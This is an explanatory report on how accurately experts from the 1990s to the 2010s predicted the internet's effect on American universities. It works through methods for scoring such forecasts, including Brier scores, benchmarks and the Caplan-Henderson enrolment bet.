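# How well experts predicted the effect of digital technology on higher education

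## What was predicted, and about what kind of system

From the mid-1990s to the late 2010s, management writers, technologists, investors and expert panels predicted that the internet would transform universities, and some predicted that it would eliminate them. The forecasts came in three waves, which accompanied the spread of the web, the growth of online degrees, and the free mass courses that Stanford University professors launched in 2011. Enough time has passed to compare many of these forecasts with what colleges, students and companies later did.

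Most of the forecasts concerned the United States, which also has the fullest records, so the evidence may not hold for countries that fund and regulate their universities differently. It is also relevant to current predictions about artificial intelligence. In *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education*, Levin (2024) looked back on a decade of massive open online courses (MOOCs), web courses that anyone may join, usually free and usually without university credit. Levin, a former president of Yale University who also ran the MOOC company Coursera, thought the forecasts of 2012 were inaccurate enough that he warned against confident predictions about artificial intelligence.

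### American colleges and what they sell

The United States has no national university system. *Distance Education at Degree-Granting Postsecondary Institutions* (2003), a federal report from the National Center for Education Statistics, put the number of degree-granting institutions eligible for federal student aid at about 4,130. States and local districts run the public colleges, which range from two-year community colleges to large research universities and teach most of the country's students. Private nonprofit colleges include Harvard, but also hundreds of small colleges that depend mainly on tuition. Investors own the for-profit colleges. The best known of these became the University of Phoenix, which was built around part-time study for working adults. A forecast about "the university" may be accurate for one of these groups and badly wrong for the others, since a rich research university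 and a small tuition-dependent college have very different finances.

Accreditation affects who can compete with existing colleges. It is a periodic review in which a private association checks whether a college's teaching, staff and finances meet the association's standards. Other colleges and many employers give little weight to credits and degrees from unaccredited colleges.

Federal student aid consists of grants and loans that students can spend at any college the Department of Education has approved. Approval requires accreditation, so a new college without accreditation has to find students who can pay the full price themselves.

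Students also pay for more than instruction. They pay for a credential that gives them access to jobs and professions. At a selective college, they pay for admission itself, because employers learn something about applicants from the fact that they got in. Many also pay for a place to live and the chance to make friends. Research universities produce research too, which brings in grants and prestige.

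Forecasters knew about this bundle but disagreed about whether it made universities vulnerable. In *Disrupting College*, Christensen, Horn and colleagues (2011) argued that it did. They compared a typical state university to a merger of a consulting firm, a washing-machine factory and a mutual insurance company, with overheads that left less money for both research and teaching. They thought a competitor that only taught could therefore charge less. The same facts also support the conclusion that the bundle protects universities, since a company with cheaper lectures replaces only one of the things that students came for.

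### The web and the virtual university, about 1995 to 2001

Distance education was well established before the web, and it ran mostly on video. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Distance Education in Higher Education Institutions* (1997) reports that a third of institutions offered distance courses in autumn 1995. Of those, 57% used two-way video, 52% used recorded video, and only about a quarter used computer-based methods such as the internet. Roughly 750,000 students took a distance course in 1994–95, when American colleges enrolled about 14.3 million students by the center's count. Only some 3,400 people earned a degree entirely at a distance that year.

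The web made it cheap to deliver courses to students at home. By 2000–01, 56% of institutions offered distance courses, and nine in ten of those institutions taught online courses that students could take on their own schedule.

It also suggested a new kind of institution, the virtual university, which would have no campus and teach only online. Thirteen western states announced one in September 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Education in a Tube*, and it opened two years later as Western Governors University. Other states copied the idea. *Virtual Universities* (Epper and Garn, 2004) counted at least 61 such ventures in 45 states, not including multi-state ones like Western Governors. Many of these were just shared online catalogues, with the member colleges doing the teaching and awarding the credit.

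The fullest early argument that digital technology would undo the university was *Electronics and the Dim Future of the University*, published in Science in October 1995 by Eli Noam, an economist at Columbia University. Noam argued that for more than two thousand years scholars and students had travelled to wherever information was stored. Networks now brought the information to them, which weakened each function of the university. Specialised researchers now had their closest colleagues elsewhere. Libraries could not keep up with the cost of print. A year of Chemical Abstracts, a reference service for chemists, had gone from $12 in 1940 to $17,400 in 1995. Private universities charged nearly $50 per student for each hour of lecture, while an electronic course, once made, could serve tens of thousands of students. Noam claimed only that such courses would be dramatically cheaper than classroom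 teaching, not that they would be better.

Noam thought commercial publishers would end up supplying electronic courses, and that a "McGraw-Hill University" might one day award degrees. Students who wanted prestigious jobs or entry to a restricted profession usually had to attend a university, but Noam called this requirement "a weak and mostly legal reed" for universities to lean on. He expected mass undergraduate and professional education to suffer most, and selective liberal arts colleges and hands-on training to suffer least.

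The management writer Peter Drucker predicted that the big campuses would be relics within thirty years. Nancy Dye, president of Oberlin, a residential college in Ohio, replied in *Virtual College*, for The Christian Science Monitor, that students learned through face-to-face relationships, with professors in the laboratory and with one another, and that an electronic substitute would leave each of them alone in a marketplace. But plenty of university leaders shared some of Drucker's alarm. Duderstadt (2000), who had led the University of Michigan and then founded a virtual university, quoted Drucker in *The Future of the Research University in the Digital Age*, alongside a former president of Cornell who wondered whether universities were dinosaurs watching an asteroid approach. Even the historian David Noble, who fiercely opposed the trend, accepted in Monthly Review's *Digital Diploma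 Mills* (1998) that higher education was entering an age of automation.

Investors and vendors saw a market in online education. The strategy+business article *E-Education Is the New New Thing*, from about 2000, put American spending on education and training at $740 billion a year. It quoted John Chambers, head of the network-equipment maker Cisco, who expected online education to "make e-mail usage look like a rounding error". The market-research firm International Data Corporation made a forecast that was easier to check, that 2.2 million college students would be in distance courses by 2002.

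The technology crash of 2001 discouraged investors more than it did experts. The National Research Council's *Preparing for the Revolution* (2002) came from a panel drawn from industry, universities and foundations. The panel expected the effect on research universities to be "profound, rapid, and discontinuous", but expected the universities to survive in much their present form for a decade or so. It considered the objection that demand for degrees would keep students coming whatever the quality of the teaching. Its main reply was that many experts, including its own members, predicted significant change. This was weak support, because the dispute was about whether those experts were right.

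A few years later, participants in the follow-up discussions acknowledged in *Envisioning a Transformed University*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that a casual observer would find the university little changed. They added, as Noam had in 1995, that futurists tend to overestimate new technologies in the near term and underestimate them in the long term. That may well be true, but a forecaster who relies on it without giving a date can always say that the predicted change is still to come.

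### Online degrees and disruptive innovation, about 2003 to 2011

The second wave centred on a more ordinary product, a degree from an accredited institution, taught wholly or mostly online and normally for tuition. Such degrees already existed; according to Levin, the University of Phoenix offered fully online bachelor's and master's degrees as early as 1989. In the second wave they grew in scale, and more established universities began to offer them. From 2008, 2tor, later renamed 2U, built and marketed online degrees for universities such as the University of Southern California in return for a share of the tuition.

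The theory behind this wave came from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who had studied how successful companies lose their markets. *Disruption in Education* (Christensen, Aaron and Clark, 2003) applied it to colleges. According to the theory, established firms keep improving their product until it is better and more expensive than many customers need. A newcomer then sells something cheaper and cruder, often to people who had not been buying at all. The cheaper product improves each year and draws in mainstream customers, and the established firm cannot easily respond because its costs and habits suit the old product.

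*Disrupting College* applied this in detail eight years later. Christensen and colleagues held that disruption needs a technology that can improve without bringing back the old costs, and a new business model built around it. They identified online learning as the technology and found the model in colleges, many of them for-profit, that did no research and prepared students for particular careers. They expected a traditional university that merely added online courses to stay otherwise as it was. The paper also projected that half of all students would take at least one online course in 2014, up from about a tenth in 2003.

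In Harvard Magazine the same year, Christensen and Horn (2011) wrote that many universities outside the top rank were being forced "to the brink of collapse". But they thought an established university could survive by setting up an independent division with its own business model, and they acknowledged that online study had not yet lowered prices for many students. Christensen later predicted large-scale closures and mergers.

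The theory was easier to test than the prophecies of the 1990s because it set out a sequence of causes, and later readers could check whether each one operated in higher education. Its proponents invited this kind of test by writing that a good theory lets people predict the result of an action ahead of time.

### MOOCs, 2011 to about 2014

In autumn 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford, opened a course on artificial intelligence to anyone online, and about 160,000 people signed up. Within a year or so Thrun had founded the company Udacity, two Stanford colleagues had founded Coursera, and Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had set up the nonprofit edX. By mid-2014 Coursera and edX had more than 150 university partners between them.

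Several million American students were already taking online courses for credit. Levin explains that MOOCs were new because they needed no live instructor. Students watched recorded videos, took quizzes and worked with each other on their own schedules, so one professor could reach a hundred thousand people at little extra cost per student. Most online degrees, by contrast, still needed teachers in proportion to students and cost about as much as the campus version. For the first time, it seemed possible for famous professors to teach enormous classes at a very low price.

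Professors feared that MOOCs would turn them into teaching assistants. Trustees hoped for relief from rising tuition, and the University of Virginia's trustees tried to dismiss their president for moving too slowly. *Beyond Retrofitting*, a policy paper on innovation in higher education, explained the excitement by saying that digital courses had made college teaching abundant, when it had been scarce and tied to a campus. The paper nevertheless described journalists' announcements of the end of college as premature.

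*MOOCs at 10*, a sceptical look back by the Canadian consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates, reports bolder forecasts. By its account, Thrun claimed that only ten institutions in the world would be delivering higher education by 2060. The internet writer Clay Shirky compared MOOCs to the MP3 file and Udacity to Napster, the file-sharing service that upended the music business. The business author Don Tapscott named a particular week in January 2013 as the end of the university as people knew it. These second-hand reports are poor evidence of what the average observer expected, because a critic chose them for their extravagance. The excitement faded as the MOOC companies turned towards paid certificates and job training.

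### Four predictions that often travelled together

Forecasters usually made several predictions at once. In a three-page article, Noam predicts that students will move to electronic courses, that these will cost far less, that commercial firms will supply them and that universities will lose their financial base. He presents each development as leading to the next, but any of them can happen without the one that follows.

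| Kind of change | Example of a forecast | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | 2.2 million students in distance courses by 2002 | Enrolment counts |
| Learning and price | Electronic courses at far lower cost | Test results, completion rates, tuition, spending per student |
| Fortunes of new providers | Publishers awarding their own degrees | Enrolment, revenue and survival of the newcomers |
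| Survival of old institutions | Campuses as relics within thirty years | Closures, mergers and enrolment at existing colleges |

By 2000–01, colleges were already adopting the technology, but not all of the predicted effects had followed. In the National Center for Education Statistics' survey for that year, about 90% of public colleges offered distance courses, against 40% of private four-year colleges. Because existing institutions were using the technology, its growth was not necessarily a loss for them. They also did not adopt it mainly to save money. Among institutions that offered distance courses, 65% called reaching new audiences a very important goal, and only 15% said the same of cutting the cost per student. The first wave of predictions therefore looks fairly accurate about use but not about closures.

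### What it means for a forecaster to be calibrated

Scoring a forecast is a separate task from judging the person who made it. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she predicts happen about as often as her stated confidence implies. For example, if she gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated, even though the other thirty stayed dry. If it rains on all hundred, she is badly calibrated, because she should have been more confident.

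A single wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster. Someone who says 70% should be wrong about three times in ten, and only a run of forecasts can show whether they miss at that rate. A miss is stronger evidence when the forecaster was very confident. Someone who says 99% should miss about once in a hundred forecasts, so a miss on the first is already a reason for doubt.

Hardly anyone in the three waves gave a probability. Noam wrote that the threats to universities "will surely arrive", which sounds close to certainty but has no date. The National Research Council's *Implications for the Research University* (2002) quotes William Wulf, president of the National Academy of Engineering, asking whether the university could disappear within a few decades and answering "Of course". He was claiming that this was possible, so the university's survival does not refute him.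 The forecasts were also not independent of each other. Dye's article and Duderstadt's lecture both repeat Drucker's line about relics, and the National Research Council panel cited Duderstadt. A dozen failed predictions of the same event by people who were reading one another are much weaker evidence of overconfidence than a dozen independent failures would be.

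## Turning a prediction in prose into a claim that can be scored

To score old predictions, a researcher first collects them by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out. The researcher then finds the original wording of each, decides what would count as success, and assigns a probability if the wording allows one.

### Collecting forecasts without picking the famous failures

People remember the predictions that later look foolish. Suppose experts made 100 forecasts about the internet in the 1990s and 60 came true. If a journalist prints only the ten silliest, all of them wrong, even careful scoring of those ten won't reveal the true success rate. This selection bias can also make forecasters look too accurate, if their admirers republish only the correct forecasts. To avoid it, a scorer should choose forecasts by features that were visible at the time, such as the date, the subject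 and the place of publication.

Elon University's Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates, and the university and Pew Research funded the work. According to Elon, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" and eight months searching books, periodicals, newspapers and the web for them. They copied every prediction they found, including those by people not on the list, and drew on nearly 500 publications. They did not mark the predictions right or wrong because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them.

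The entries on education vary more than the famous failed predictions suggest. Some are extravagant. For example, Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, said in 1994 that schools ["as places, as buildings, will disappear"](Elon University).

According to an entry in Elon University's database of internet predictions, Lewis Perelman wrote in Wired in 1993 that the classroom was about as useful to a modern economy as a Conestoga wagon. Other forecasters were more cautious. In 1995, Chris Dede of George Mason University suggested that prestigious universities might offer standard courses nationwide, taught by telegenic authorities. In the passage Elon preserves, he expected these courses to appeal to commuter students but not to people who wanted a residential college. A 1994 report, *Realizing the Information Future*, held that remote access might come to matter more than campus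 life for many older students, according to its Elon entry. New Statesman (2016) ended a jokey article on old internet predictions by sending readers to the database for "weird and wonderful" ones. Anyone who uses it that way will leave out cautious predictions like these two and bring back the selection bias.

The database favours prominent people because the search started from 200 prominent names, and Elon's team acknowledged that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who wrote whole books of predictions, are over-represented. A scorer would also have to clean the entries before counting them. The same passage from William Mitchell's book *City of Bits* appears in two entries. In a 1993 entry, Dator proposes what should go into a "Virtual University Bill of Rights", which can't be scored because it is a wish rather than a prediction. The collection also stops in 1995, so it includes Drucker's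 views on the future of copyright but omits his views on the future of the campus and everything from the waves of online degrees and MOOCs. The expert surveys of 2004 and 2011 avoid some of these problems, since everyone in them answered the same questions.

A scorer also has to decide who counts as an expert. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists eight categories, from "Research Scientist/Illuminator" to "Advocate/Voice of the People". One coder chose each label and one other person checked it. People can reasonably disagree about such labels. Noam was a professor of economics and finance who directed an institute on telecommunications. Yet in *6.033--Computer System Engineering*, Saltzer (1996) gave MIT students questions about Noam's article, the first of which was what special qualifications the author had. The suggested answer began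 "Apparently, none". A scorer should settle the definition before looking at the results, to avoid deciding afterwards that the people who were wrong were never experts.

The collection should also include predictions by sceptics. The Irish Times' *Cyber campus can't beat the real thing*, a reply to Drucker from about 1997, predicted that distance learning would "certainly not replace, nor dinge in any way" the university campus. This is a much stronger claim than that campuses would survive, so it could be false even if Drucker was wrong. Forecasters with mixed records should be included too. Times Higher Education's *Learning in the 21st century was predicted to change radically* looked back at the forecasts of Sir Douglas Hague, a former chairman of Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Hague correctly predicted that competition would push up the pay of top professors, but he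 also expected information technology and videoconferencing to revolutionise teaching. A collection limited to failed technology forecasts would include only the second prediction.

### Finding the original words

Drucker's quotation changed as people repeated it. Forbes published it in an interview dated 10 March 1997, but it was already circulating by email on 27 February. The fullest extract from that time is in a mailing-list post by Jones (1997), *Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*. It opens with the line about relics, then says "Universities won't survive" and compares the change to the arrival of the printed book. Drucker then complained that the cost of higher education had risen as fast as that of health care, with no visible improvement in quality. He said colleges had already begun to teach students elsewhere by satellite and two-way video, which cost far less. The extract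 ends with "The college won't survive as a residential institution."

Other writers quoted different parts of the interview. Brier and Rosenzweig, in The Nation in 2002, included another sentence about how print had taken more than 200 years, and Dye's article includes one that calls today's buildings "totally unneeded". No single extract is complete, so a formal score should be based on the printed interview. But Duderstadt's *Transforming the University to Serve the Digital Age*, adapted from a 1997 speech, quotes the opening sentences in the same words as Jones, which is some evidence that the extracts are accurate.

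The paraphrases are less reliable. In The Christian Science Monitor, Dye wrote that Drucker expected students to "go to college on the Internet", but the technologies in Jones's extract are satellite and video. The blog post *Online education versus the traditional university* (2013) attributes to Drucker a sentence about the future lying "outside the traditional classroom" that is not in the 1997 extracts. It also omits the thirty-year deadline, and its author judged that the forecast had failed fourteen years before it was due. Early in the pandemic, *Will Zoom and COVID-19 Accelerate Drucker’s 1997 Prediction?* kept the deadline but dropped the complaint about cost and joined separate sentences without marking the gaps. It concludes that fulfilment is "only a matter of time", which gives no date by which the forecast could be said to have failed.

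### Setting the measure, threshold, date and data source

The third step is to write resolution criteria, which are the measure, threshold, date and data source that decide whether the forecast came true. Some forecasters supplied most of these themselves. In 1995 the magazine Network Computing asked internet pioneers and administrators about the year 2000. Robert Heterick, president of Educom, an association concerned with computing in universities, predicted that "about 15 percent of education will be done on the Net", in an answer preserved by Elon University. He also gave the total as 40 million course enrolments a semester, based on more than ten million students taking four courses each, so 15 percent would be six million enrolments.

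Even this forecast leaves the scorer some choices. The scorer could count only courses taken entirely online, or also those taken partly online. "About 15 percent" might include 12 percent. The federal survey of distance courses for 2000–01 covers a full academic year, so the scorer would have to compare its count with two semesters of enrolments. None of these decisions is difficult, but each could change the verdict if the result is close.

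It is best to set the scoring criteria before looking up the outcome. With an old forecast this is often impossible, because the scorer already knows roughly what happened and may unintentionally choose the threshold that gives the expected answer. One safeguard is to have somebody who has not seen the data write the criteria. Another is to score several readings of the forecast and publish every result.

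### Attaching a probability

Elon's researchers found that the most common sign of a prediction was the word "will". People use it for things they consider likely as well as things they consider certain, and they have little reason to add qualifications in a magazine interview. If a forecaster gave no number, the scorer can record a hit or miss, or calculate the score for a range of plausible probabilities and show how much it varies. Words like Dede's "may" and "could" are compatible with either outcome, so the scorer can't fairly record a hit or miss or assign them even a range of probabilities.

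Where there are probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Σ means adding up the squared differences between p and o. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The table shows the calculation for five invented forecasts, dated 2000, about what one college would do by 2005.

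| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It offers an online course | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| It offers a fully online degree | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Its tuition rises faster than inflation | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| It merges with another college | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| It closes | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | **0.168** |

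This forecaster did better than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.25. Most of her score comes from her prediction about the online degree. If she had been certain of it, that one overconfident answer would have raised her average to 0.24 and removed nearly all of her advantage.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose ten of 100 colleges close. One forecaster gives every college a 10% chance of closing. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but her forecasts don't show which colleges are in trouble. Another gives 60% to the ten that close and 20% to the ninety that survive. He is badly calibrated, since all the colleges he rated at 60% closed and none of those at 20% did. Yet he gets a better score, 0.052, and his forecasts would tell a student choosing a college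 far more.

One forecast cannot show calibration, because the frequency of a single event is always either 0% or 100%. Even twenty forecasts are not many. A perfectly calibrated person who says 90% twenty times should expect two misses, but if the events are independent, they will have five or more about 4% of the time by chance.

### Three readings of Drucker's forecast

Unlike most forecasters, Drucker gave a date, and his thirty years end in March 2027. He did not say what would make a campus a relic, so the thresholds below are a scorer's choices. The data cover the United States, which was also the main subject of his complaint about costs.

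| Reading | What must be true by March 2027 | Data source | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the big universities have gone | Fewer than 17 institutions have 30,000 or more students, about half the 1998 number | Federal enrolment tables | Failing: 104 in autumn 2020 |
| Middling: students no longer live at college | Fewer than one million people live in student housing | Census | Failing: 2.8 million in 2020 |
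| Generous: much teaching has left the campus | At least one student in ten is fully online | IPEDS | Met |

The strict reading takes "Universities won't survive" literally. In autumn 1998, 33 American institutions had 30,000 or more students, according to the federal table *Size of enrollment of degree-granting institutions, by type and control of institution*. Tables from the National Center for Education Statistics show that the number rose to 83 in autumn 2009 (*Number of degree-granting institutions and enrollment in these institutions*, 2010) and 104 in autumn 2020 (*Number of degree-granting postsecondary institutions and enrollment in these institutions*, 2021). In 2020, institutions of this size enrolled about a quarter of all students, up from about a twelfth in 1998.

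These tables are an imperfect measure of campuses because they count institutions, some of which have several campuses and some of which hardly have one. On EdTech's *Deeper Look at Fall 2023 IPEDS Data, part I* ranks Western Governors and Southern New Hampshire as the two largest universities by fully online enrolment, and a count of big campuses should exclude those online students. But the problem is too small to make the forecast correct. Both universities are private, and the number of public institutions with at least 30,000 students still rose from 31 to 88. There is also no sign of a late collapse. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) put total enrolment in autumn 2026 at 0.2% above the year before, with undergraduate numbers at public four-year institutions up 0.3%.

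The middle reading relies on Drucker's statement that the college would not survive "as a residential institution". This may well be what he meant, since a relic can still be standing after its original use has ended. Someone who replied to Jones's post in 1997, in *Re: Drucker Says "Universities Won't Survive"*, already took this to be the key phrase. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New 2020 Census Results Show Group Quarters Population Increased Since 2010* (2021) reported 2,792,097 people in student housing in 2020, 10.7% more than in 2010. The next census is in 2030, so a scorer who wants a figure for 2027 has to name another source in advance. The choice of source is unlikely to matter, because the number would have to fall by almost two-thirds to meet the threshold.

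Under the generous reading, Drucker was right that rising costs and new technology would move a lot of teaching off campus. Residua's *Drucker on Universities* (2005), a letter to The Economist, defended him this way after the magazine's obituary said he was wrong about universities. The letter points to the "explosion of distance learning" and adds that universities had escaped becoming relics partly by following Drucker's advice. But if the survival of universities counts in Drucker's favour, and their disappearance would have too, then nothing could have counted against him. The result also depends on the threshold. The forecast succeeds if it requires one student in ten to be fully online, but fails if it requires one in two.

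Drucker's forecast therefore counts as a success only if we ignore "relics" and "won't survive", the words that made it famous. Without criteria, people have reached opposite verdicts on the same sentences. PJ Media's *Dispatches from the Education Apocalypse* (2017) quotes a 2011 New Republic article that described the big universities as bigger and richer than at almost any time before. The PJ Media writer thought they were imploding so fast that 2027 seemed "somewhat generous".

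Drucker gave no probability. If "will" meant 90%, a miss on the strict reading would give a Brier score of 0.81. At 99% the score would be 0.98, and at 60% it would be 0.36, which is still poor.

### Why Noam's article is harder to score

Noam's 1995 article is better argued than Drucker's remarks but harder to score as a forecast. A reader can dispute any step of Noam's case that networks would weaken each of the university's functions. However, he set no deadline or threshold, and described a system "ready to collapse in slow motion" once alternatives became possible.

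Many of the central claims in Noam's article are also conditional. Students will migrate away from the campus "if alternative instructional technologies and credentialing systems can be devised", and the university's economic foundation will erode if its dominance falters. If the condition is not met, the forecast cannot be scored as right or wrong. Employers' continued preference for ordinary degrees would therefore count against Noam's expectation that alternatives would arrive, but not against his account of what they would do. The blog post *electronics and the dim future of the university* (2012) praises the article as "exceptionally far-sighted". That may be a fair comment on the reasoning, but it does not identify any prediction that had come true.

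Some parts of the article can still be tested. Noam thought private donations were likely to decline, and a scorer could check the direction against records of giving. He gave no date, so the scorer would have to choose one. Noam also ranked kinds of education by how much they would suffer, and a ranking can be scored for discrimination without probabilities. A scorer could compare how enrolment and finances changed in each group over the following thirty years. Noam could be right about the order even if he greatly overestimated the damage.

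## Choosing a benchmark: no change, past trends and wagers

A forecast can come true without showing any skill. For example, it took no insight to predict correctly in 2009 that most American universities would still be open in 2019. A scorer should therefore compare each forecast with what a simple rule would have predicted from the same data. An expert may give good reasons for a forecast and still be no more accurate than the rule.

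### Two simple rules

The no-change forecast repeats the latest figure. The trend forecast assumes that the figure will go on changing at its recent pace:

Trend forecast = y + h × (y − x) / k

Here y is the latest figure, x is the figure from k years earlier, and h is the number of years ahead.

For example, 26.5% of Americans aged 18 to 24 were enrolled in four-year colleges in 1999 and 29.6% in 2009, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) table *Percentage of 18- to 24-year-olds enrolled in college, by level of institution* (2020). The no-change forecast for 2019 is therefore 29.6%. The trend forecast adds another decade's growth of 3.1 points, for a total of 32.7%. The actual figure was 30.4%, so the no-change forecast missed by 0.8 points and the trend forecast by 2.3.

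The no-change rule did better in that decade but had usually done worse before. Across all starting years from 1983 to 2009, the average ten-year error is 3.0 points for no change and 2.3 for the trend, which did better because the share rose for most of that time. As with thresholds, reporting both results is safer than choosing one after seeing the outcome.

The trend forecast also depends on how far back the scorer looks. The share slipped from 29.6% in 2009 to 28.3% in 2012. Extending that three-year trend gives about 25.3% for 2019, whereas extending the previous decade's trend gave 32.7%. Short windows are risky because the figures come from a household survey, where a change of a point or so over a few years can be mostly sampling noise.

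If the expert gave a probability, the benchmark should also be a probability, which can come from the base rate. The table contains 27 ten-year spans that end in 2009 or earlier, and the share did not fall over any of them. These spans overlap, so they contain less than four decades of separate evidence, which is too little to rule out a fall. Someone who knew only this history might reasonably have given a large fall a 10% chance.

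### How accurate the official projections are

NCES regularly projects college enrolment about ten years ahead. It assumes that historical patterns will continue and uses forecasts of population, income and unemployment. According to its *Projections of Education Statistics to 2030*, the enrolment projections leave out the cost of college and the effect of distance learning. They are therefore a fair test of how well a forecaster could do without considering the internet.

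NCES measures accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, the average percentage by which its projections missed in either direction. The college enrolment figures below come from NCES's *Projections of Education Statistics to 2017* (2008), which checked seven past editions. The other figures come from similar NCES checks on degrees and on schools.

| Quantity projected | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
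|---|---|---|---|---|
| College enrolment | 1.5% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Bachelor's degrees awarded | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 12.1% |
| Public school enrolment | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Private school enrolment, to grade 8 | 3.9% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 19.2% |

Public school enrolment is easy to project because most of the future pupils have already been born and the law requires them to attend school. College is a choice, and the ten-year error in projecting its enrolment is about four times as large. With 21 million students, an error of 10.9% is about 2.3 million people. If online education had drawn a million students away from college, it would not have been detectable from total enrolment alone, since the projections are often off by more than that for ordinary reasons. Drucker's forecast that the big campuses would become relics implies a far larger change, which would be easy to detect.

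A no-change forecast can be about as accurate as the official models. Enrolment fell from 21.0 million in 2010 to 19.0 million in 2020, so a no-change forecast made in 2010 would have been 10.5% too high. That error is for a single decade, and the official models' average error covers earlier decades, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

The official models also missed the downturn after 2010. Fredman, a reporter for an association of student aid administrators, wrote that NCES expected enrolment to rise from 20 million in 2015 to 22.6 million in 2026. Higher Education Today's *NCES Releases Report Projecting Educational Statistics To 2027* (2019) reported that the next edition of the projections cut the expected growth from 13% to 3%, for a period shifted one year later. About 19 million students were enrolled in autumn 2023.

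### Caplan and Henderson's bet

In October 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan offered a bet on the future of college, and David Henderson, who wrote for the same economics blog, accepted. The terms were unusually exact (Econlib, 2011). They specified the NCES table and its latest figure, 29.6% for 2009. Caplan would win $100 from Henderson if the 2019 figure was at least 26.7%, and would otherwise pay him $100. The bet was off if NCES discontinued the series.

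According to the signalling theory of education, which Caplan relied on, employers value a degree mainly because finishing one is evidence that a person is intelligent, conscientious and willing to conform, and much less because of what the courses taught. Caplan expected a cheaper and easier substitute to attract "the lazy and the weird" first. Employers would then think less of its graduates, so ambitious students would stay away and the substitute would remain a niche product. If this is right, better teaching software does little to threaten universities, and making a degree easier to get reduces its value.

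One of Caplan's readers, Glen Raphael, later objected, with good reason, that if online colleges taught better, a few adventurous students and employers would switch, others would follow, and studying online would eventually become conventional. Caplan's argument explains why the first students to switch would face a penalty, but not how many would have to switch before the penalty disappeared.

When the 2012 figure stood at 28.3%, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2014) that he would lose if current trends continued. Instead, the share rose to 30.4% in 2019, and Henderson (2022) conceded that he had "lost spectacularly". The 2019 figure was 3.7 points above the threshold, almost five times the figure's standard error, so sampling error can't explain the result. Henderson lost even though the starting year had helped him. The share had jumped from 27.8% in 2008, and a threshold 10% below the 2008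 figure would have been 25.0%.

In a comment on Econlib (2022), Henderson recalled giving himself about a 35% chance of winning. His Brier score is therefore (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225. This is better than the 0.25 he would have scored with a forecast of 50%, but worse than the 0.01 he would have scored with the 10% suggested by the base rate in the table.

This score is weak evidence about Henderson's judgement, since it covers only one forecast. Henderson also gave his estimate of a 35% chance after he knew the result, when it is easy to remember having been more doubtful. The estimate does show that someone can accept a bet without expecting to win it. At even odds, Henderson stood to lose $30 on average. He said he enjoyed betting and doubted Caplan would have offered him two to one. Another reader suggested that Henderson, as a professor, might have been hedging, since a collapse in demand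 for college would at least have won him $100.

The bet is a better test of demand for degrees than of demand for campuses. The table includes students at four-year colleges however they study, so a 20-year-old taking an online degree at home counts the same as one living in a dormitory. It leaves out everyone over 24, although online colleges recruit many older students. A large move from campus to online degrees could therefore have left the figure unchanged.

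The outcome also depended on the bet being about four-year colleges. Henderson would have narrowly won a bet on two-year colleges on the same terms. In the same table, the share of young people enrolled in them fell from 11.7% to 10.3%, a relative drop of 12%.

The result also doesn't establish the signalling theory. The share could have held up because students learn useful skills, because many jobs require a degree, or because people enjoy college. Experiments in which researchers send employers invented job applications test Caplan's claim about employers more directly. Online education was also only part of Henderson's reasoning. He had expected students to turn away from college because of new ways of getting a credential, growing reluctance to take on debt, and dislike of campus politics.

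### The bet that lost its data

Caplan later made the same kind of bet with Samuel Knoche, a student at Fordham University. The starting point was 29.9% in 2015, and the 2025 figure would decide the bet. Knoche paid $500 in advance. Caplan would pay him $1,200 if Knoche won and $200 if Knoche lost, which allowed for interest. Owen Long took a $500 bet on the same terms in December 2018, according to Econlib (2018).

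The terms that Caplan posted on Econlib are slightly inconsistent. Knoche wins if the share falls by more than 10%, which would put the threshold at about 26.9%, but the terms give it as 26.6%. Both men would have had a reason to claim victory at a share of 26.8%.

The larger problem is that the 2025 figure does not exist. The table draws on questions the Census Bureau adds each October to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that nobody collected the October data, then or later. Rodgers, in *A Missing Piece*, calls this the first gap in the monthly series since 1976 and is confident that the education questions were not asked. The figures the Census Bureau (2026) released in May were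 for October 2024.

The bet therefore cannot be settled as written. The terms entitle Knoche to a refund with 3% annual interest if the series is discontinued, but they do not mention a single missing year. The two men could agree to use the 2024 or 2026 figure, or call the bet off. The monthly survey for November 2025 is a poor replacement because it does not separate four-year colleges from two-year ones.

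Caplan would probably have won. NCES's *College Enrollment Rates* (2024) puts the share at 31% in 2022, after the worst of the pandemic. Winkelman, Levanon and de Zeeuw, in *College Numbers Down, Degrees Up*, found that four-year enrolment rates held steady to 2023 and overall enrolment among young adults then rose by more than a point by mid-2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 23 forecasters answered the question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* with a combined estimate of 95%. They may have been right about enrolment, but their forecast can't be scored because the figure it depended on was never collected. Naming a second data source in advance would have prevented this problem.

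### Offers to Clayton Christensen

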